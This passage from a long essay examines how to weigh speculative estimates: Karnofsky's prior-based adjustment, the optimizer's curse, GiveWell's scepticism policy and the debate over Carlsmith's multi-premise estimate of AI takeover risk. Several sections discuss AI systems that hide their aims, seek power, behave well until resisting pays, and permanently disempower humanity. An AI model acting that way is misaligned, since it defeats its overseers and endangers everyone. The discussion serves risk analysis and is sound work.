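The speculative estimate makes almost no difference. If the claim and its uncertainty both grow to a million, the result is 1.000001. But if the uncertainty stays at 1,000 while the claim grows to a million, the result is about 2, and for a claim of a billion it is about 1,001. So the formula produces a cap like the one in sandboxing only when larger claims are also more uncertain, which they often are. Someone who multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous number of future people also multiplies the error in the guess, even if the star count behind that number is accurate.

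Karnofsky thought this answered the mugger without anyone having to settle on a tiny probability. He had seen people who felt too unsure to put the chance of some claim below one in a million multiply that chance by 10⁵⁰ lives, get 10⁴⁴, and confidently conclude that one charity was overwhelmingly valuable. In his view, people that unsure have an estimate that could lie almost anywhere between zero and 10⁴⁹ lives, so it should hardly change what they already believe about donations in general.

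He wanted to be someone who would refuse the mugger but happily pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was. Capping how much any outcome can matter would not by itself distinguish the two offers.

He also did not think the formula ruled out work on preventing human extinction. Donors can reduce their uncertainty by getting to know the people and the issues, and he believed in taking precautions against the worst threats one can think of, even without a precise estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked him to add that it considered the risk it was working on highly probable.

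### Noisy measurements or rival hypotheses?

In the comments on the GiveWell essay, Beckstead tried the formula on two fairly precise models. One puts the value of an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other puts it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089.

This is 89 standard deviations below the second model's estimate, so it is almost impossible under that model. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, because it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Swapping the two uncertainties would raise the answer to about 9,911, and he saw no justification for such a large change.

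Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable, since the first model implies even greater confidence that the value is low. He thought the case seemed strange only because the two curves barely overlap. But two sound measurements of the same thing almost never differ by so much, so the lack of overlap supports Cotton-Barratt's view that one of the models must be badly mistaken.

Bell curves handle this kind of conflict poorly because they assign almost no probability to extreme errors. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, a 2019 guide to statistical software, explains that a prior without heavy tails always produces a compromise with the data, while a heavy-tailed prior has little influence when the data contradict it. If Beckstead's first model had heavy tails, the answer would be close to 10,000.

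Beckstead's own first instinct was to give each model a probability of being right and take the average:

E = Σ Pr(mᵢ) × eᵢ.

Averaging his two models with equal probabilities gives 5,500. The same method again lets huge claims dominate the estimate, even when they are unlikely to be right. If a speculative model that gives 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the prior of 1 is right otherwise, the average is 10.99. If the speculative model gives a billion instead, the average is about ten million.

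The two methods differ in what they assume about the models. Weighting by uncertainty suits models that are imperfect measurements of one quantity, such as readings from two bathroom scales, while averaging by probability suits rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Suppose a dealer thinks a painting has a 10 per cent chance of being a Rembrandt worth $10 million and is otherwise a copy worth $1,000. Its expected value is about $1 million, and the dealer would be foolish to ignore the chance that it is a Rembrandt because that possibility is more speculative.

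Karnofsky agreed that averaging would be right for mutually exclusive models, but he meant his models as overlapping ways of thinking about one decision. Cotton-Barratt thought neither assumption could be quite right, because no model is entirely accurate and different models can share information. The better method depends on what a person is unsure about. Doubt about the cost of vaccinating a child resembles doubt about a bathroom scale, while doubt about whether a mugger has magic powers, or whether advanced AI would resist human control, is more like doubt about the painting. Sandboxing an argument of the second kind requires a further reason, such as having no sound way to choose the probability.

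### Fat tails, medians and shared errors

Many readers of the 2011 post had objected to its use of bell curves. Ord thought that both bell curves and log-normal curves, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, were wrong for the mugger. He noted that even health programmes in poor countries don't fit a log-normal curve exactly, since some do net harm and others save more money than they cost.

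*Model Stability in Intervention Assessment*, by a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such priors imply great confidence that nothing is much better than what we have already seen. Yet the best public health programmes seemed to do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst. One optimistic estimate put the cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk at 12.5 cents. If that were true, the work would be more cost-effective than malaria nets by about the same factor as nets are more cost-effective than the worst health programmes. The estimate may well be wrong, but it is hard to dismiss just because the gap is so large.

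The same essay raises the deeper objection that Karnofsky's adjustment is correct for a noisy measurement of a fixed quantity, but an argument is rarely like that. Finding a careful argument that an action has enormous value is some evidence that enormous values are possible, because such arguments should be easier to find if they are. An adjustment that ignores this evidence will penalise unusual conclusions too heavily. The evidence is weaker if clever people can easily build similar arguments for false conclusions.

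Karnofsky's 2014 page includes a worked example with very fat-tailed distributions, which leave a real chance of extreme values. The most speculative model still had little influence on the combined result. Cotton-Barratt noticed that the example called its medians expected values. Karnofsky then added a note saying that the page uses medians because such fat tails make the means unrealistically high. The speculative model had a median of 22,545 and a mean of about 156 billion.

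The distinction matters because expected value is a mean. The medical research project in the donor's example has a median result of zero lives saved but an expected value of 14.5. Comparing medians leaves out the rare successes, and the dispute is about how much those should count. Karnofsky also published the means. When he made the speculative model far more optimistic and far more uncertain, the combined median fell from 961 to 896 and the combined mean rose only from 5,289 to 5,310, so his conclusion holds for both measures, at least in this example.

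It does not hold in general. The example combined the models by taking a geometric mean of their distributions, which for two models means multiplying the distributions and taking the square root. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that even an uninformative model then has an effect. Combining a prior with a flat distribution means taking the square root of the prior, which fattens its tails and can raise the mean without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped Karnofsky with the method, agreed and explained that they had written the passage when they were still multiplying the distributions without taking a root.

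Models can also share errors. Suppose that expert opinion and a charity's track record each suggest a value of 1, that a calculation suggests 10, and that all three have an uncertainty of 1. The formula gives 4. If the experts were only repeating the track record, the two should count as one, and the answer is 5.5. Colin Rust, a reader of the GiveWell essay, supplied a version for partial overlap:

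E = Σ Wᵢⱼeⱼ / Σ Wᵢⱼ,

where the sums run over every pair of models and W is the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table that records the size of each model's error and how closely the errors move together. To use it, a donor would have to know how often experts and common sense go wrong together, for which there is seldom any data.

The choice of weights matters even with two ordinary models. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses estimates that combine direct and indirect evidence on clean-water programmes. For one programme, the indirect model had the lower variance, so it received three quarters of the weight. This put the estimated benefit about 20 per cent below GiveWell's. Different weights could halve GiveWell's earlier figures or raise them by about 40 per cent.

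### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) considers whether people who allow for their own errors about small probabilities can escape the mugger while still maximising expected value. His dialogue continues a story by Bostrom. A mugger asks Pascal how likely he is to keep his word, then promises enough days of happy life to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Pascal's friend Arnauld urges him to make a plan for the next mugger.

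In their first model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the rest have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, for every mugger. The next mugger offers a reward that would be worth one and a half wallets if Pascal's guess at that mugger's chance were right. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is worth about 0.75 wallets at the average chance, and he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the promised reward must be 10,000 times as large, so the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets and he should accept. Pascal should therefore refuse such offers from muggers who seem more honest and accept them from muggers who seem less honest.

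Pascal objects that he should ignore guesses he knows to be worthless. Arnauld replies that Pascal's real guesses are worth something, and that he could misjudge how much. They then suppose that Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. The high guesses raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is nearly four times the middle figure. Pascal therefore has reason to scale down his higher estimates. But the discount is always finite, so a mugger can overcome it by promising more.

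Russell's result differs from Karnofsky's because their priors differ. Karnofsky's prior covers how much good an action is likely to do, whatever the mugger promises. Pascal's prior is about how likely the mugger is to be honest, so a larger promise makes the deal look proportionally better. Limiting the weight of an uncertain argument in Karnofsky's way requires already believing that actions as valuable as the argument claims are extremely rare. His prior therefore partly includes the tiny probability that he hoped to avoid assigning to the mugger's claim. Karnofsky accepted that the combined models would make some propositions very improbable, but thought that any reasonable view must do the same.

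Arnauld still sees some practical benefit in the correction, because charities do not ask donors for their probabilities and then adjust the payoff to match. A finite discount may therefore be enough to change a donor's choice between malaria nets and a speculative project.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best will usually turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser introduces it by imagining that Karnofsky receives a complex analysis showing that work on AI risk has astronomical expected value, and asking whether Karnofsky is right to be sceptical.

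Suppose several options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates will be about 0.85 too high on average, and the highest of thirty about 2 too high, because the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error. One reader illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is reliably labeled 50. The other nine have rough labels, the highest of which is 60, but each of those boxes contains 45 coins.

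In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty programmes. Their true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The estimates had errors of about 50 lives for the fifteen well-studied programmes and about 200 for the fifteen speculative ones. An evaluator who trusted the estimates chose a speculative programme 93 per cent of the time, usually wrongly. Always choosing the best-looking well-studied programme saved nearly twice as many lives.

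Smith and Winkler's remedy is to multiply each estimate, measured from the prior, by

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²).

This gives 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative estimate has to be four times as high to rank equally. The simulated evaluator did better with this correction than with any of the simpler rules. But the discount depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If the true effects of speculative programmes also varied four times as much, their factor would be 0.8 too. Wiblin's worry about rare but enormous successes concerns such a case, where a heavy discount would be a mistake.

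Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that donors can rarely apply the remedy because it requires a record of past estimates and measured results, which most causes lack. The analyst first guessed that the chance of someone building a working computer copy of a human brain within his lifetime was 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and finally settled on 1 in 1,000. A prior made of such guesses would add little. He finds it odd that Karnofsky claims to have a prior but says it can rarely go into a formula, since anyone who can sketch a prior can do the calculation. He thinks Karnofsky is describing ordinary good judgement. He agrees with much of it, and recommends checking a cause against several different models and testing those models in practice.

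### GiveWell's policy

GiveWell faced the same issue when Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for criticisms of its work, proposed estimating a range of cost-effectiveness for each programme and basing decisions on a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell rejected this in December 2023 because its staff already correct doubtful inputs, so a second penalty would count the same doubt twice. For example, one study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10 per cent. GiveWell cuts that effect by 87 per cent, to about 1.3 per cent, because no other study has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. By contrast, GiveWell takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine almost at face value.

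The staff also found places where they had not been sceptical enough. To allow for insecticide resistance, they had reduced the estimated effect of malaria nets by 59 per cent in Chad but by only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria. Most of that difference probably came from noisy tests. They decided to correct such inputs and to publish ranges for the most important ones. In an early example, they estimated that nets in Uganda were 18 times as valuable as giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times.

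Neither Haber's rule nor GiveWell's corrections can account for a factor that the model leaves out, which GiveWell gave as a reason to keep using cluster-style reasoning. Its staff still treat cost-effectiveness as the most important consideration, but they also ask what experts think, whether the organisation has a good record and whether the case makes sense without the numbers. They don't always convert the answers into the same units. The staff had also asked decision-makers in finance and philanthropy about their methods, and none would rely entirely on a quantitative model.

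titotal was not fully convinced, because GiveWell seems to correct each programme separately without allowing for its own selection of the best ones. Replacing calculations with gut feeling would not help either, since gut feelings have errors too, and choosing the option that feels best brings the same curse. GiveWell acknowledged that it had no settled way of weighing the considerations outside its models. It also could not say whether 87 per cent was the right cut for deworming, because nobody can observe the true effect.

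## Multiplying the premises of the AI risk argument

A speculative estimate is easier to check if its author splits it into steps and puts a probability on each. The economist Robin Hanson did this in 2009 for cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that later technology can revive them. His ten conditions included the survival of civilisation, a freeze good enough to preserve the relevant details of the brain, and workable scientific models of brain cells. In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky called this an excellent example of sequence thinking. With all ten at 50 per cent, the bottom of Hanson's range, the chance of revival is

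0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent,

while ten at 80 per cent, the top of the range, give 10.7 per cent, about a hundred times as much.

Hanson then estimated the value of a 5 per cent chance to someone earning $50,000 a year. He valued a year of life at twice the person's income and discounted later years at 2 per cent, which made a very long second life worth $5 million. He halved this because people may only half identify with whoever wakes up. Five per cent of $2.5 million is $125,000, roughly the price of the most expensive cryonics at the time. The purchase would be worth $2.50 if Hanson had overestimated the probability of one condition by a factor of 50,000, as in Karnofsky's warning.

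That mistake makes an outlandish plan look too good. But multiplying can also make an event look far too unlikely, which matters more when the event is a disaster.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to AI while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 people will have permanently lost control of the world to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. The estimate excludes disasters that people cause by misusing AI. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

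His first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He put the probability of this at 65 per cent, relying on colleagues' research, expert opinion and his own judgement.

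He gave a probability of 80 per cent to the next premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. Planning seems useful for much of the work people want AI to do. His main doubt was that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do that work just as well.

The alignment premise holds that making these systems safe in the situations they will meet will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. An unsafe system might look attractive because it hides its aims, because its developers are overconfident, or because they fear losing to a competitor. But training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests should catch many problems. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 40 per cent.

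He then gave 65 per cent to the premise that some of these systems will go on to seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Smaller accidents would probably come first and put people on their guard, but he expected the least careful developers to press ahead and others to follow. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still a long way from losing control of the world. So he gave only 40 per cent to the premise that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Finally, he gave 95 per cent to the premise that this would be an existential catastrophe, leaving a little room for the possibility that the machines would create a good future. The result is

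0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent.

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit every premise, and he called the numbers highly unstable. His low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals of about 1 and 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. If he had only become certain that such systems were coming and that companies had strong reasons to build them, that would also have been enough to raise the total to about 10 per cent.

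Multiplying six premises at 60 per cent each gives a probability of about 5 per cent. At 80 per cent each the result is 26 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 53 per cent. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim about 2070 is nearer 60 or 80 per cent, yet that difference changes the result by a factor of more than five.

Carlsmith had two further doubts, both based on outside views. The story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues already worried about AI. Karnofsky's cluster thinker would weigh these doubts separately from the argument, but Carlsmith tried to allow for them within his probabilities, and admitted this was difficult.

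### The multiple-stage fallacy

Each of Carlsmith's numbers is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. For three claims the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule is exact, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be one that handles AI badly, where each of six premises has a 90 per cent chance, or one that handles it well, where each has a 30 per cent chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is should give every premise, taken alone, a probability of 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, but the true chance that all six hold is

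0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27 per cent.

The premises tend to be true together because they share a cause. Once five have come true, the forecaster should be almost sure that they are in the badly run world and should give the last premise a probability of about 90 per cent.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (March 2016) named the habit of getting a misleadingly low probability by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. His example was the political forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but the prediction-market figure was 74 per cent.

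Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate at the start might not have been crazy, and one surprising result cannot refute a forecast of 2 per cent. He objected to the figure for the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four difficult tests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. People find it hard to change their minds that much about something they are only imagining. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because a probability of 90 per cent feels overconfident to them.

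Carlsmith discussed this criticism in his report. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises: such systems will be feasible, safe ones will be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones will cause an existential catastrophe. He gave these probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

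In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Carlsmith had "enacted a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy", and he suspected that estimates like Carlsmith's had governed Open Philanthropy's grants. Elsewhere he described the incentives premise as an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build AI that acts as an agent. Other researchers pointed out that the premise was about strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. One of them still agreed with his main charge, arguing that AI could take over even if those incentives were weak.

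### Soares's alternative numbers

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in more detail in his review of the report, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the three premises of the short version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. He then gave the premises of the six-premise version 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He took the drop as a sign that he too had not fully allowed for the fallacy.

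Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each stage about 50 per cent. Multiplying three such stages gives 12.5 per cent, and multiplying six gives about 1.6 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected little more than the multi-stage format.

Soares's numbers give 69 per cent in the same six-stage format that gave Carlsmith 5 per cent. Most of this gap comes from Soares's views on AI progress and on warnings. He expected AI capabilities to improve in jumps, so he thought that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also didn't expect warnings to help, because he thought governments would not stop risky research on viruses even after Covid-19 had cost the world about ten trillion dollars.

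Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling and was considering a higher figure for disempowerment. But he thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments would respond with research bans and perhaps threats of war. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he did not expect AI to fail so conveniently. Regrouping the premises would not settle this disagreement, because it is about AI and governments.

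Soares could still answer that the format had led Carlsmith to choose middling numbers. One way to test this is to ask people for the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of their answers for each premise. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, considered the same six premises. Their median answers multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but when asked for the chance that all six were true, they said 1 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of the report, gave figures that multiply to 44 per cent and an overall estimate of 65 per cent.

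Both comparisons suggest that multiplying probabilities gives a lower estimate, but both are imperfect. The product of the median answers to separate questions need not equal the median answer to the overall question, and Kokotajlo may have been counting disasters in which one of the premises is false. Even a fivefold correction would leave the superforecasters' estimate far below Soares's.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

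An argument is conjunctive if all of its premises have to be true, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe is conjunctive. The matching argument for survival is disjunctive, because people will avoid this particular disaster if any one of the six premises is false. Carlsmith's appendix included disjunctive versions in case readers thought scepticism meant giving every claim a low probability. These versions gave about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster.

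Soares replied that this did not address the fallacy. A cautious person who gives a 50 per cent chance to each of six ways to survive will end up 98 per cent sure of surviving. He thought it more natural to ask what has to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Soares used these figures, which were not his own estimates, to show that the choice of which outcome's conditions to multiply largely determines the answer.

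Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity really needs all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance. The difference is large. If people still had a 40 per cent chance of surviving when something on the list was missing, the total would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40 ≈ 54 per cent.

Carlsmith also argued that some claims really are conjunctive. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities in that case. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. If a hidden factor links several premises, it should become a premise itself. For AI, he suggested two such factors, very fast progress and general incompetence in how societies respond. But he saw little reason why the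 technical difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when AI arrives or how well governments behave, and treating such things as separate is not a fallacy.

Disjunctive arguments can mislead just as badly, as a forecaster pointed out in the discussion of Carlsmith's post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Someone who hears of several routes to an outcome, none of them too improbable, may conclude that the outcome is very likely. Five independent routes with a 20 per cent chance each do give the outcome a 67 per cent chance. But if all five depend on the same assumption, and it has a 25 per cent chance of being true, the chance of the outcome cannot be more than 25 per cent.

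### In defence of staged estimates

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky called absolutely ridiculous and egregious. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had explained this in a footnote. He said he had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much to the total probability. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had passed a threshold he had set beforehand.

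Kaufman admitted that it is hard to properly imagine that several unlikely things have already happened. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect the cryonics estimate. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3 per cent chance of being frozen well and staying frozen. If that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. Nobody can adjust some thirty probabilities for every explanation of this kind.

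Even so, Kaufman thought the method was usually better than guessing the total. He said it works much better than a single guess when businesses predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those that lead to a purchase. It also makes people consider what could go wrong, which helps with the over-optimism that Kahneman saw in his textbook team. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, reported that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. The forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's draft said that good forecasters often do this, though the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. He thought it works because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

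These successes do not fully carry over to AI. A business can count how many people get through each step, and a forecaster of elections or wars soon learns the result. Carlsmith had neither kind of feedback. He also had the more modest aim of letting people see where they disagreed. He noted in his report that condensing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on.

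Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the conclusion itself implausible. In the discussion of the *Draft report* he said that a 5 per cent risk implies 95 per cent confidence that this disaster won't happen, and the world looked to him like one in which it would. He complained that effective altruists often published low numbers because they sounded prudent, and wrote that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism." Carlsmith agreed that it is cautious to look at the higher estimates when deciding how much to worry, but he wanted his best guess to be unbiased. He also doubted that many critics would accept his probability for each premise and object only to multiplying them. Soares's review supports that doubt, since Soares disagreed with nearly every number.

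The steps also help researchers gather evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different list of claims. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and researchers can test this on existing systems.

### Philosophers against particular premises

Several philosophers reviewed Carlsmith's report, including David Thorstad and David Wallace. The table shows their probabilities beside those of Carlsmith and Soares. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

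| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Thorstad | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Safe ones much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 90% | 0.1% | 30% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 75% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% | no figure |
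| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.00002% | 2% |

Wallace's total is only a few percentage points lower than Carlsmith's, but the two reached their totals for very different reasons. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would build such systems by 2070. If they became feasible, his other answers would imply a 17 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment, against about 8 per cent for Carlsmith. Wallace should therefore become the more worried of the two as AI improves, which the totals alone don't show.

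Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be feasible, but he rejected much of the rest of the argument. He wanted a stronger positive argument that capable AI systems would tend to seek power, and he was sceptical that they could disempower humanity permanently. His total of about one in five million is so low mainly because he assigned 0.1 per cent to the alignment premise and 0.5 per cent to disempowerment. Replacing only those two numbers with Carlsmith's would raise the total to 0.7 per cent.

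Carlsmith does give a positive argument, which is that power is useful for almost any goal and developers do not directly control what their systems aim at. This argument has gaps, and Carlsmith himself thought the alignment premise was more likely false than true. But Thorstad's probability of 0.1 per cent requires near certainty that the problem will be manageable, and doubts about an argument for danger do not justify that certainty. His number makes more sense if he began by assuming that strange claims are almost always false, but then he needs to defend that assumption.

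Thorstad has also argued against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. He expects progress to slow as good ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks emerge. This is a serious objection to Soares's picture, in which a system may go from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's, because he deliberately put less weight on self-improvement than earlier writers had. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct failures. They might still fail to do so if safe systems cost more to build than risky ones, or if an unsafe system behaved well for years because resisting was not yet worth the risk. So Thorstad's argument is a good reason to lower the probability of disempowerment, but it doesn't refute the AI risk argument.

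### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Its claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so they don't need to estimate when anyone will build it or whether anyone will want to. This removes Carlsmith's first two premises. Four others must still all be true: the AI ends up with aims its makers did not intend, those aims are incompatible with human survival, the AI is able to defeat us, and nobody is able to correct it in time.

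The authors defend most of these steps disjunctively. They argue that training can produce the wrong aims in countless ways, and that nearly any aim is easier to achieve with resources that people are using. They expect a superintelligence to win without claiming to know how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without predicting its moves. They treat survival as conjunctive, because developers have to get many things right the first time and nobody will be left to try again after a failure.

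This last argument can itself commit the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky described. In a fictional dialogue about the book's reasoning, a pessimist imagines that two dozen things change between the tests and the moment when failure becomes fatal, and says that engineers will never solve them all in advance. The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If each solution has a 95 per cent chance of working and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all 24 work is about 29 per cent. If one sound method handles most of the changes, the chance could be much higher. Engineers on land can build machines that work in submarines, but the comparison is limited because a superintelligence actively looking for weaknesses would be a harder test than the sea.

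The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk in stages when he reviewed the book. He gave a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents and a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned. He then gave a 30 per cent chance that better methods also fail, 40 per cent that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that the systems could kill or disempower everyone. These multiply to 2.6 per cent.

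Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the book's view in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He granted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger had avoided the most obvious errors, but warned that telling yourself you have allowed for the earlier stages doesn't mean you have. Bentham's Bulldog had already responded to this concern by arguing that a candidate who passes three of Silver's stages will probably pass the others, while people might well find a way to align AI even if ordinary training fails. He thought a story deserves some scepticism because it has several controversial steps.

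Both points have some force. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than optimists believed, so better methods are more likely to fail as well. Raising the probability that they fail from 30 to 60 per cent doubles the total to 5.2 per cent. If developers who had failed twice were also worse at responding to near misses, so that they carried on 70 per cent of the time, the total would reach about 9 per cent. Links between the stages can therefore more than triple the estimate, but they do not bring it near the certainty in the book's title. To get there, someone would have to show that better methods are almost sure to fail, and rearranging the stages cannot establish that because it is a claim about engineering.

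Bentham's Bulldog did not find 2.6 per cent reassuring, and Harms praised him for a mood that he thought most sceptics lacked.

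## The train to crazy town

Losing everyone alive would be a disaster on almost any moral view, so a 2.6 per cent chance of it is alarming even without further philosophical argument. Bostrom's argument about how many people might live if humanity settles space led some effective altruists to go further and conclude that lowering such risks matters more than anything else a donor could do. In January 2021 Cotra described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how the argument had divided Open Philanthropy, and said, "I sometimes think of it as a train going to crazy town."

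The train starts from the premise of Bostrom's calculation, that creating a happy person counts as a gain. This seems to imply that a bigger happy world is better than a smaller one, which in turn seems to imply that donors should put almost everything into humanity's survival. Each conclusion is harder to accept than the one before.

The staff who funded global health and animal welfare got off the train before existential risk became the only thing that mattered, while the longtermists stayed on. Those who got off did not hold on principle that future people count for nothing, and they supported Target Malaria, a project to eradicate malaria, partly because later generations would benefit. Some doubted that creating people is good. Others doubted that anybody could affect the risk of extinction, or would ever learn whether they had. All of them were reluctant to drop every other charitable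 aim because of one philosophical argument. Both sides made calculations, but Cotra said that the near-termist staff used numerical estimates far more, and she compared them to economists and the longtermists to philosophers.

She thought there were further stops, including the doomsday argument. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and makes either ten numbered boxes or ten billion, each with a person inside. Someone steps out and sees that their box is number three. If they began with even odds, they should now be almost certain that there are only ten boxes, because a given person is a billion times as likely to be in box three if there are ten. By the same reasoning, people who seem to live at the very start of a long history should suspect that it will be short. This gives a donor who boarded the train to protect an enormous future a reason to think that future will never happen.

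People usually resist this by treating their own existence as evidence. Ten billion boxes hold a billion times as many people as ten boxes, so waking up at all is evidence for the larger number, exactly strong enough to restore even odds. But this reasoning also favours any theory on which more people are having one's present experiences. Cotra joked that it gave her an "infinity-to-one update that the world is just tiled with Rob Wiblins" talking to her on Skype.

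The simulation argument is another stop. A huge future civilisation might run many simulations of the period just before it spread into space. Anyone who seems to live in that period may therefore be in a simulation, where efforts to prevent extinction may do nothing for the far future. Like the doomsday argument, it relies on a premise longtermists share, that the future could contain an enormous number of minds, so they cannot easily dismiss it as irrelevant.

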